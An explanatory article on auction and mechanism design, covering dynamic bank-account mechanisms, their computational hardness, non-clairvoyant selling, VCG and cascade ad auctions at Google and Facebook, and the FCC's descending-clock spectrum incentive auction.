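The bidder is indifferent about the balance only if today's value is independent of tomorrow's. If tomorrow's value always equalled today's, a buyer with a value of 2 would gain nothing by being honest, but would gain 1 by claiming a value of 1 and paying 1 today.

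Even when values are unrelated, honesty earns a buyer only as much on average as lying. A buyer who values today's item at 4 gains 3 on average by reporting honestly, but could claim a value of 1 and gain exactly 3 with no risk. A cautious buyer would therefore lie, and the seller would earn 2 instead of 3.5.

### The best mechanism and simple substitutes

Mirrokni and colleagues prove that for every mechanism that makes honest bidding the best strategy and meets the no-loss constraint, some bank account mechanism earns at least as much and gives the bidder the same average gain.

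Their proof compares different histories of reports. Suppose the bidder expects the same gain from the remaining rounds after either of two histories, but the seller expects to earn 20 after one and 22 after the other. The seller can use the rules that earn 22 after both, without changing the bidder's expected gain. If the seller does this for all such histories, the rules for the remaining rounds depend on the past only through the bidder's expected gain, which is a single number. *Optimal Dynamic Auctions are Virtual Welfare Maximizers* (2018) states the corresponding result for several bidders, with a separate balance for each.

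Ashlagi and colleagues independently reached a similar result while requiring a bidder's gain to be at least zero in every round. Mirrokni and colleagues show that this requirement, though it sounds stricter, costs the seller nothing, because the seller can move payments earlier so that the bidder never falls behind, without changing the total.

In the best mechanism that Ashlagi and colleagues describe, the bidder pays the full value of what they get in every round except the last. In the example, a buyer who values today's item at 8 pays 8, then gets tomorrow's item free along with 4.5 in cash, which leaves the seller with 3.5.

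The seller finds the best rules by working backwards. For each average gain c that it might promise the buyer, it calculates the highest welfare that tomorrow's sale can produce, which in the example is 1 + c, up to a maximum of 2.5. It then chooses today's rules, taking into account what each promise makes possible tomorrow. This calculation confirms that no truthful mechanism without losses can earn more than 2.625 in the example. Ashlagi and colleagues also give a method that gets as close as the seller likes to the best mechanism in a reasonable time, if each item has a limited list of possible values.

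A seller with one bidder can guarantee at least half of the best possible revenue by a simpler method, choosing at random between two mechanisms. In the first, the seller posts the best price in every round and ignores the past. In the second, the bidder's chance of getting an item depends only on earlier reports, and the bidder pays for that chance in full in every round except the last, when the balance is settled.

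Linking the rounds can raise revenue much more than in the example. Mirrokni and colleagues consider two items whose values follow a smooth version of the same pattern, so that every price up to the highest possible value earns 1. Pricing the items separately earns 2 in total, while the best linked mechanism earns more than 4.6 if values can reach a million.

### When the best mechanism is hard to find

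Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, study the sale of two phones, one now and one in three years, to a buyer whose values for them may be related. They show that in the best mechanism without random choices, the buyer reports a value for the first phone and the seller then sets one price for each phone. But choosing those prices is NP-hard under the no-loss constraint.

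The proof by Papadimitriou and colleagues uses the same dinner-party problem as the proof for winner determination. Each guest stands for one possible value of the first phone. For each value, the seller has two sensible pairs of prices, one slightly more profitable than the other. The proof sets the probabilities of the second phone's values so that two guests who have quarrelled cannot both get the more profitable pair, because a buyer with one of those values would gain by claiming the other. To maximise revenue, the seller must therefore find the largest group of guests in which no two have quarrelled.

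The problem becomes easy if the two values are unrelated, or if the first phone has only a few possible values. It is also easy if the seller may choose prices at random. Instead of charging 3, for example, the seller can toss a coin between 2 and 4. The average price is the same, and a buyer with a value of 2 now sometimes buys. The seller therefore only needs to consider prices that equal a possible value, and a linear program can find the best probability for each. This works for any number of rounds if the number of bidders is fixed and each bidder's values are unrelated to the others'.

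Papadimitriou and colleagues left open whether the two-phone problem would be easier if the buyer could end with a loss. Long sequences can be hard for other reasons. In *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Zhang and Conitzer (2021) study a more general problem, where the organiser's decisions can also change the participant's later situation. They give an efficient way to compute the best mechanism, under several participation rules, when the number of rounds is fixed. When the number of rounds can grow, even guaranteeing slightly more than seven-eighths of the best result is NP-hard.

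The best decision in a round may depend on everything that has happened so far. Zhang and Conitzer show that rules based only on the current round and situation can do arbitrarily worse than rules that use the full history. When bidders' values are independent from round to round, bank accounts avoid this difficulty because one number is enough to summarise the past.

The buyer must also trust the seller to honour a promised price. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that, if the seller cannot make binding promises about the second sale, the best mechanism needs several exchanges of messages before the first sale is complete.

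### Selling without a forecast

The linked offers require the seller to know today how much tomorrow's item is likely to be worth. *Dynamic Mechanism Design in the Field* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to such forecasts among the reasons sellers have rarely used dynamic mechanisms. *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies non-clairvoyant mechanisms, whose rules for each round depend only on that round and earlier ones.

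In the simplest case, the seller gives today's item away and sets the balance to the value the buyer reported for it. Tomorrow, the seller learns how likely each value of the new item is. It then charges the lower of the balance and the new item's average value, and sets a price for the item at which the buyer's average gain equals that charge.

| Value today | Chance | Charge tomorrow | Price tomorrow | Seller's average income |
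|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 or 8 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The seller earns 2.25 on average, which is more than separate prices earn and 86% of the best possible 2.625. The buyer cannot end with a loss because the charge is never more than the value of the free item. But the seller must be able to collect what the buyer owes, as with payment by result.

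If there is no item tomorrow, the seller has earned nothing, although it could have charged 1 today. A seller without a forecast must treat today's buyer the same way in both cases. Mirrokni and colleagues use this conflict to prove that no non-clairvoyant mechanism can guarantee more than half of what the best mechanism with a perfect forecast would earn.

For two rounds, they reach exactly one half. Today the seller tosses a coin to decide whether to give the item away or charge the best price for it. Tomorrow it tosses a coin to decide whether to charge in advance, as above, or post the best price. In the example, the seller earns 2.125 if there is a second item and 0.5 if there is not.

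With one buyer and any number of rounds, the seller can choose at random in each round among giving the item away, charging in advance and posting the best price. This guarantees at least a third of the best revenue, but in the two-day example the seller earns at most 1.75 this way, compared with 2 from separate prices. With several bidders, a similar mixture that includes a second-price auction guarantees a fifth of the best revenue.

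Over a long sequence, the seller can do much better. It builds up the balance by giving away a shrinking share of the items, about 20 of the first 100 and 300 of the first 10,000. It offers the rest for an advance fee equal to the average value, as long as the balance covers it. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that over T rounds, the seller's revenue falls short of the items' total average value by an amount that grows no faster than √(T log T). In the example, the seller's income per round approaches 2.5, as much as it could earn with advance fees and no protection. Nearly every item goes to the buyer, so almost no welfare is lost.

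This result requires that values never exceed some limit and that no item's average value is too close to zero. With an average value of 2.5 and a maximum of 8, the proof rules out a balance too small for the next charge only after about 600 million billion rounds. The balance probably becomes large enough far sooner, because it would already average about 50 after 100 rounds.

### Weaker and stronger protection

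A ban on charging people is weaker than a ban on losses. *Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu, 2025) studies an employer who can pay a worker but cannot charge one. The worker's cost of working changes from day to day, and only the worker knows it. If the employer could take a deposit, it could return the money only if the worker turned up every day, and so get full attendance while paying just the average cost. Without a deposit, the employer can achieve a similar effect by holding back pay the worker has already earned.

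In one of Liu's examples, a day's work is worth 2 to the employer and costs the worker between 1 and 2, with every amount equally likely. Over three days, the best mechanism without random choices pays 4.82 for working all three days, 2.76 for the last two, 1.14 for the last one and nothing for any other pattern. The employer gains 1.01 on average, compared with 0.75 from offering a separate wage each day.

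An honest worker can still lose money. A worker whose cost is 1.2 on the first day expects to gain by starting. If the next two days each cost 1.9, the worker does best to continue, because stopping would forfeit all the pay, but still loses 0.18 overall.

Some people refuse to take even a temporary loss, perhaps because they cannot borrow or do not trust the seller. Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2025), in *Dynamic Rental Games with Stagewise Individual Rationality*, show that an owner can use this refusal to distinguish between renters who value the rental differently. Suppose the owner offers six days at 2 a day, or five days for a single payment of 4 on the first day. A renter who values each day at 3 would gain 6 from the six-day offer and 11 from the five-day offer, but rejects the five-day offer because it would mean a loss of 1 on the first day. A renter who values each day at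 4 accepts it and gains 16.

The renter with the lower value therefore gets more days and pays three times as much, although both chose honestly. In ordinary auctions of this kind, honest reporting requires that a higher value never gets a renter fewer days.

Berzack and colleagues prove that an owner who wants the highest revenue or welfare gains nothing from such first-day payments, because a menu of rentals with the same rate every day does just as well. First-day payments help when the aim is to maximise what renters gain after paying, because they let the owner reserve long rentals for people with high values while charging them little in total.

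## What have advertising platforms and spectrum regulators done about these problems?

Advertising platforms have used VCG where the best allocation is easy to find. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the country's commercial radio spectrum, used an auction with falling prices instead, because nobody could find the best allocation for its problem. Under either system, an honest participant with simple preferences never pays more than their bid or sells for less than a price they have accepted.

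### Pricing the slots on a page

When a page has room for several ads, the platform can auction the slots. Advertisers bid per click, and higher slots get more clicks. Suppose the upper of two slots gets 200 clicks a day and the lower one gets 150, whichever ads they show. A click is worth 10 to Ana, 9 to Ben and 4 to Cleo. The best allocation puts Ana in the upper slot and Ben in the lower one, for a daily welfare of 2,000 + 1,350 = 3,350.

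| Advertiser | Others' best welfare without the advertiser | Others' welfare in the chosen outcome | Payment | Price per click | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2,400 | 1,350 | 1,050 | 5.25 | 950 |
| Ben | 2,600 | 2,000 | 600 | 4.00 | 750 |
| Cleo | 3,350 | 3,350 | 0 | – | 0 |

This calculation takes little computing because the platform only has to sort the bids and work upwards from the lowest slot. The lower slot costs 150 × 4 = 600, the value Cleo would have got from it. The upper slot costs the same 600 plus 50 × 9 = 450, the value to Ben of its 50 extra clicks. If some ads are more likely to attract a click than others, the platform sorts them by bid times the probability of a click.

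*The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) describes a way to charge click by click, so the platform does not need to know the click rates in advance. Each click on the upper slot costs Ana 9, which is Ben's bid. Each click on the lower slot earns her 5, the difference between Ben's bid and Cleo's. Over the day she pays 1,800 − 750 = 1,050. This is a form of payment by result, but an honest Ana cannot lose money, because she never pays more than the next bid for her own clicks, and other people's clicks only reduce her bill.

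Search engines mostly used a simpler rule, the generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for each click. In the example, if Ana bid her true value, she would pay 9 per click and gain 200. If she bid 8, she would drop to the lower slot, pay 4 per click and gain 900. Advertisers therefore bid less than their values. In the equilibrium with the lowest revenue, Ben bids 5.25 instead of 9, and everyone pays the VCG amounts.

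### What Google and Facebook did

Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google, report that Facebook used VCG for ads on its social network. Google had introduced the generalised second-price auction for search ads in February 2002. A few months later its main designer, Eric Veach, devised a truthful auction, which Varian recognised as VCG. Google considered switching that summer but shelved the idea because the existing auction was growing fast and needed the engineers' attention, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise the bids they were used to. In the example, if Ben kept bidding 5.25 after a switch, Ana's payment would fall from 1,050 to 862.50.

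Google returned to VCG in 2012 for contextual ads, which match the text of the page they appear on. By then it also had to decide how many ads to show and how large to make them. If a page has one highly relevant ad and several mediocre ones, enlarging the relevant ad and showing it alone can bring more clicks. Suppose Ana's enlarged ad would get 350 clicks, worth 3,500 to her, while two ordinary ads would be worth 3,350 in total to their advertisers. The platform shows only Ana's ad and charges her 2,400, the most value Ben and Cleo could have got without her. Varian and Harris write that the older auction made it hard to decide when to enlarge an ad and how much to charge for it.

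Contextual ads sometimes also competed in exchanges that used ordinary second-price auctions, where honest bidding is best, so honest bids could be entered there unchanged. Advertisers also no longer had to guess whether their ads would appear in a vertical list, where clicks fall quickly from one position to the next, or in a horizontal one, where they hardly fall.

The system went live in late 2012. Varian and Harris describe it as reasonably close to a pure VCG auction, with differences caused by many awkward special cases, and say that "it seems to be working well". They give no measurements of welfare or of how honestly advertisers bid. They also note that VCG gives advertisers a reason to be honest but does not necessarily give one to the publishers who sell the space.

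These accounts describe past practice, and the 2012 system is no guide to what Google does in 2026. *Adopting the Cascade Model in Ad Auctions* (Farina and Gatti, 2017) still lists Google and Facebook as users of VCG for contextual ads, and attributes its absence from search to fear of the cost of switching. In 2021, however, Google announced that AdSense, its service for placing ads on other publishers' pages, would move to a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid.

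### When one ad takes clicks from the next

The calculation is harder if an ad affects the ones below it, because a viewer who finds what they want in the first ad may never look at the second. Farina and Gatti use a cascade model, in which the viewer reads down the page and the chance of continuing depends on both the slot and the ad just seen.

Suppose there are two slots, and the slots themselves do not drive viewers away. Each ad's value per viewer who sees it is the value of a click times the chance of a click.

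| Advertiser | Value per viewer who sees the ad | Chance that the viewer reads on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 8 | 0.9 |
| Cleo | 4 | 1 |

Sorting by value puts Ana first and Ben second, for a welfare of 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.6. Putting Ben first gives 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, the highest possible. Under VCG, Ana pays 4 per page view, because Ben and Cleo would get a total of 12 without her and get 8 with her. Ben pays 5 by the same calculation. Ana gains 5 and Ben gains 3.

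With 1,000 ads and 10 slots there are nearly 10³⁰ possible lists. Nobody has proved that finding the best one is hard, but researchers believe it is, and no fast exact method is known. Farina and Gatti recommend a method called sorted-ads, which keeps VCG truthful because it is maximal-in-range, meaning that it picks the best list from a set fixed before the platform sees any bids. The platform first picks some random orderings of all the ads. Once the bids are in, it finds the best list that keeps the ads in order for each ordering, working backwards from the last ad and deciding whether to include each one. It then uses the best of these lists. The ordering Cleo, Ana, Ben gives Cleo above Ana, worth 14. Any ordering with Ben before Ana gives the best list overall.

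Farina and Gatti tested the sorted-ads method on data from Yahoo. With 1,000 ads, 10 slots and 2,000 orderings, it reached 99% of the best possible welfare on average in about 5 milliseconds. A second method usually found the exact optimum but took about half a second, which they consider too slow for a search engine. They prove that sorted-ads always reaches at least half of the best possible welfare if every slot is equally likely to lose the viewer, and conjecture that the same bound holds in general.

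The tests are limited evidence about a real platform for two reasons. The Yahoo data did not record which ads had appeared together, so Farina and Gatti had to choose at random the chances that a user reads on. They also first ran a program that discards ads that cannot be in the best list. Because that step depends on the bids, the proof of truthfulness does not cover the combined procedure.

### Can an advertiser who pays per click lose money?

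Farina and Gatti charge advertisers only for clicks, and set the price by dividing the payment per page view by the chance of a click. An honest advertiser then never pays more for a click than it is worth to them. If viewers who see Ana's ad click half the time, her click rate in the second slot is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Her payment of 4 per page view becomes 4 ÷ 0.45 = 8.89 per click, which is less than the 20 a click is worth to her. If she paid 4 for every page view, she would lose 4 whenever nobody clicked.

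This works like paying a back-up provider per call, which removed the loss when the chances of success were public. Here the platform estimates the chance of a click, so advertisers cannot lower their price by misreporting it. If the estimate is wrong, advertisers may gain by lying, but the price per click still cannot exceed the bid, because the platform uses the same estimates to choose the list and set the payments.

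The protection applies only to each click, so an advertiser can still lose money if too few clicks lead to sales. If one click in twenty leads to a sale worth 200, a click is worth 10 on average. An advertiser who honestly bids 10 and pays 5.25 for each of 30 clicks loses 157.50 if none of them leads to a sale.

AI-written answers raise a more general form of the same problem, because each combination of ad and position can have its own chance of a click. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Gao and Cai, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this case, assuming that the reader stops after the first click. Suppose three ads would get clicks from 50%, 40% and 60% of readers if each appeared alone. Shown together in that order, they would get clicks from 50%, 20% and 18%. The mechanism always shows the last ad but includes the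 first with probability 10/19 and the second with probability 5/7. Each ad then gets 10/19 of the clicks it would get alone, or about 26%, 21% and 32% of readers.

Because every ad is scaled by the same fraction, the expected welfare of each lottery follows a simple formula, and a computer can quickly find the best lottery. The list of lotteries does not depend on the bids, so bidding honestly is best for advertisers on average over the random draws. Welfare is always at least half of the best possible, and it averaged 85–93% of the best possible in tests on small artificial examples. The best earlier method with a proven guarantee of honest bidding averaged 35–49%. These guarantees depend on accurate estimates of click rates. When Jiang and colleagues added large errors to the estimates, welfare fell to 26% of the best possible in the worst case.

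### Why the FCC could not use VCG

In 2016 and 2017, the FCC held its incentive auction to move radio frequencies from television to mobile internet. The agency bought broadcasting rights from television stations, moved the remaining stations into fewer channels and sold the cleared frequencies to wireless companies.

Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, who advised the FCC, use an example of three stations in a line to explain the problem in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (2017). The northern and southern stations use channel 4, and the central one uses channel 3 to avoid interfering with either. Suppose the stations' rights are worth 3 (north), 4 (south) and 9 (centre) to their owners, and each of two wireless companies would pay 12 for channel 4 if it were clear everywhere.

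If every station owned its current channel, the north and south stations would both have to sell. VCG would pay them 12 − 4 = 8 and 12 − 3 = 9, while the winning company would pay 12, leaving a deficit of 5. In 2012 Congress gave stations a weaker right, to broadcast on some channel with little interference. The FCC could then buy the central station instead and move the other two to channel 3. Competition from the central station lowers the VCG payments to 9 − 4 = 5 and 9 − 3 = 6, a total of 11, which the company's 12 covers. There would still be a deficit if the wireless companies valued the channel at only 10.

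VCG's calculation was the greater obstacle. The United States and Canada had almost 3,000 stations, and about 2.7 million constraints ruled out particular pairs of channels for particular pairs of stations. Even checking whether a given set of stations fits into the remaining channels is NP-complete. VCG requires finding the most valuable set that fits, then repeating the calculation for each winner. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could not complete even the first calculation at national scale in weeks on powerful computers.

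An approximate answer would have been too inaccurate to set prices. Milgrom and Segal (2019), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two totals used to set a station's payment changes that payment by 20 times the average station's value. Stations also could not have checked the calculation, because the law kept bids confidential.

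### Falling prices and a feasibility checker

The FCC used a descending-clock auction, in which it started with high offers to stations and lowered them in rounds, handling the stations one at a time.

1. A program called a feasibility checker looks for a way to fit the station into the remaining channels, along with all the stations that have already refused to sell.
2. If the checker finds none, or runs out of time, the station's price freezes.
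3. Otherwise the price falls, and the station either accepts the new price or leaves the auction for good and stays on air.

When no price can fall further, the FCC buys the rights of every station still in the auction at the last price that station accepted. In the example, suppose the FCC always offers the central station twice as much as the others, because it interferes with more stations. The central station leaves when its offer falls below 9. The others no longer fit alongside it, so their prices freeze at 4.5 each. The FCC pays 9 in total, compared with 11 under VCG, and reaches the best outcome.

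With other values, the clock can lead the FCC to buy the wrong stations. If the rights of the northern and southern stations are worth 1 and 5, the southern station leaves first, when its offer falls below 5. The central station's price then freezes at 10, and the northern station's price keeps falling until it leaves too. The FCC buys the central station, worth 9, when it could have cleared the channel by buying the other two, worth 6 together.

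An honest station cannot lose by selling, whatever the other stations do and however badly the checker performs, because it leaves as soon as the offer falls below its value. Stations can also easily see that honesty is their best strategy, since they only need to know that their price never rises and that they can leave whenever it falls. No group of stations can cheat in a way that benefits all of them, whereas under VCG the northern and southern stations could each raise the other's payment by bidding less.

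Here, a station's gain or loss is measured against staying on air under the new channel plan. A station that refused to sell could still have to change channel, and the rules allowed any one other station to interfere with up to 0.5% of its audience.

The checker mattered because each failure froze a price too early and made the auction more expensive. No existing program was good enough, so Leyton-Brown and colleagues built one for this auction alone. They generated more than a million test problems from simulated auctions, then had a computer search for the combination of solvers that handled them best. Their program, SATFC, solved over 96% of new problems within a minute. The best existing solver of the same kind solved about 80%, and the best general-purpose optimisation program less than 40%.

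The FCC avoided a deficit by reducing the number of channels it tried to clear whenever the sale did not cover the purchases. It first tried to clear 21 channels, which would have cost $86.4 billion against $23.5 billion in revenue. The auction closed at the fourth attempt with 14 channels. Broadcasters received about $10 billion, and wireless companies paid about $19.8 billion. VCG cannot accommodate such a spending limit, because a station could gain by misreporting its value. If the FCC had a budget of 10 in the first example and cancelled any purchase above it, the northern station could claim a value of 4 instead of 3. Both payments would then be 5, the purchase would go ahead, and the station would gain 2 instead of nothing.

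Buyers had less protection than sellers. *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction* compares the format used to sell the licences with the FCC's traditional one. The new format needed fewer rounds but lowered efficiency and revenue in simulations and laboratory experiments. Bidders could also end up committed to spending more than their budgets.

### How close the clock came to the best outcome

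Nobody can say how efficient the real auction was, because nobody knows the stations' true values or the best national outcome. Milgrom and Segal report five simulations limited to the 202 stations in and around New York, a problem small enough for computers to find the VCG outcome. Finding it took more than 90 days of processor time on average, compared with an hour and a half for the clock auction.

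Leyton-Brown and colleagues describe the same simulations and others at national scale. The table combines their results. Value lost is the total value of the stations that went off air, so lower is better.

| Comparison | Scale | Value lost | Payments to stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock auction instead of VCG | 202 stations | 0.8–10% higher | 14–30% lower |
| Simple checker instead of SATFC | 202 stations | 26–70% higher | 44–91% higher |
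| Simple checker instead of SATFC | National | 145–233% higher | 228–299% higher |
| Same offer to every station | 202 stations | Little change | 36–54% higher |

The clock auction lost 5% more value than VCG on average and cost 24% less. These figures are based on the assumptions that each station has its own owner, who bids honestly, and that the model used to generate the stations' values is right.

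The result in the last row depends on the model of station values. The FCC made lower offers to stations with fewer viewers, which was politically contentious. *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2023) simulated the national auction with two models of these values. Dropping the lower offers raised costs by 5–39% under the older model, but keeping them raised costs by 2–5% under a new model based on bids that the FCC had released.

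Newman and colleagues also found that clearing channels in stages raised the average value lost by 5–26% and the average cost by 4–50%, compared with an auction where the final number of channels was known from the start. They put the benefit of SATFC, the custom-built checker, at just over 20% on both measures. This is lower than the table's figure because they compared SATFC with the best existing solver instead of a simple method.

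Two features of the real auction weakened the case for honest bidding. First, stations could accept a smaller payment to move to a less desirable band instead of selling outright, and this third option meant that honesty was no longer obviously best. Newman and colleagues estimate that the auction would have cost 20–30% more without it. Second, some investors bought several stations in the same area. If one company owned both the northern and the central station in the first example, it could withdraw the central one when the offers to the other stations reached 10. Those offers would then freeze, and the company would sell the northern station for 10 instead of 4.5.

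Milgrom and Segal could not tell how much such tactics affected the real auction, because the bids were secret when they wrote. The FCC used a related descending-clock auction in 2018 to buy broadband service for areas that lacked it. When Newman and colleagues wrote, however, the FCC had held only one auction of the full design, so they had one set of real bids to build their model from.
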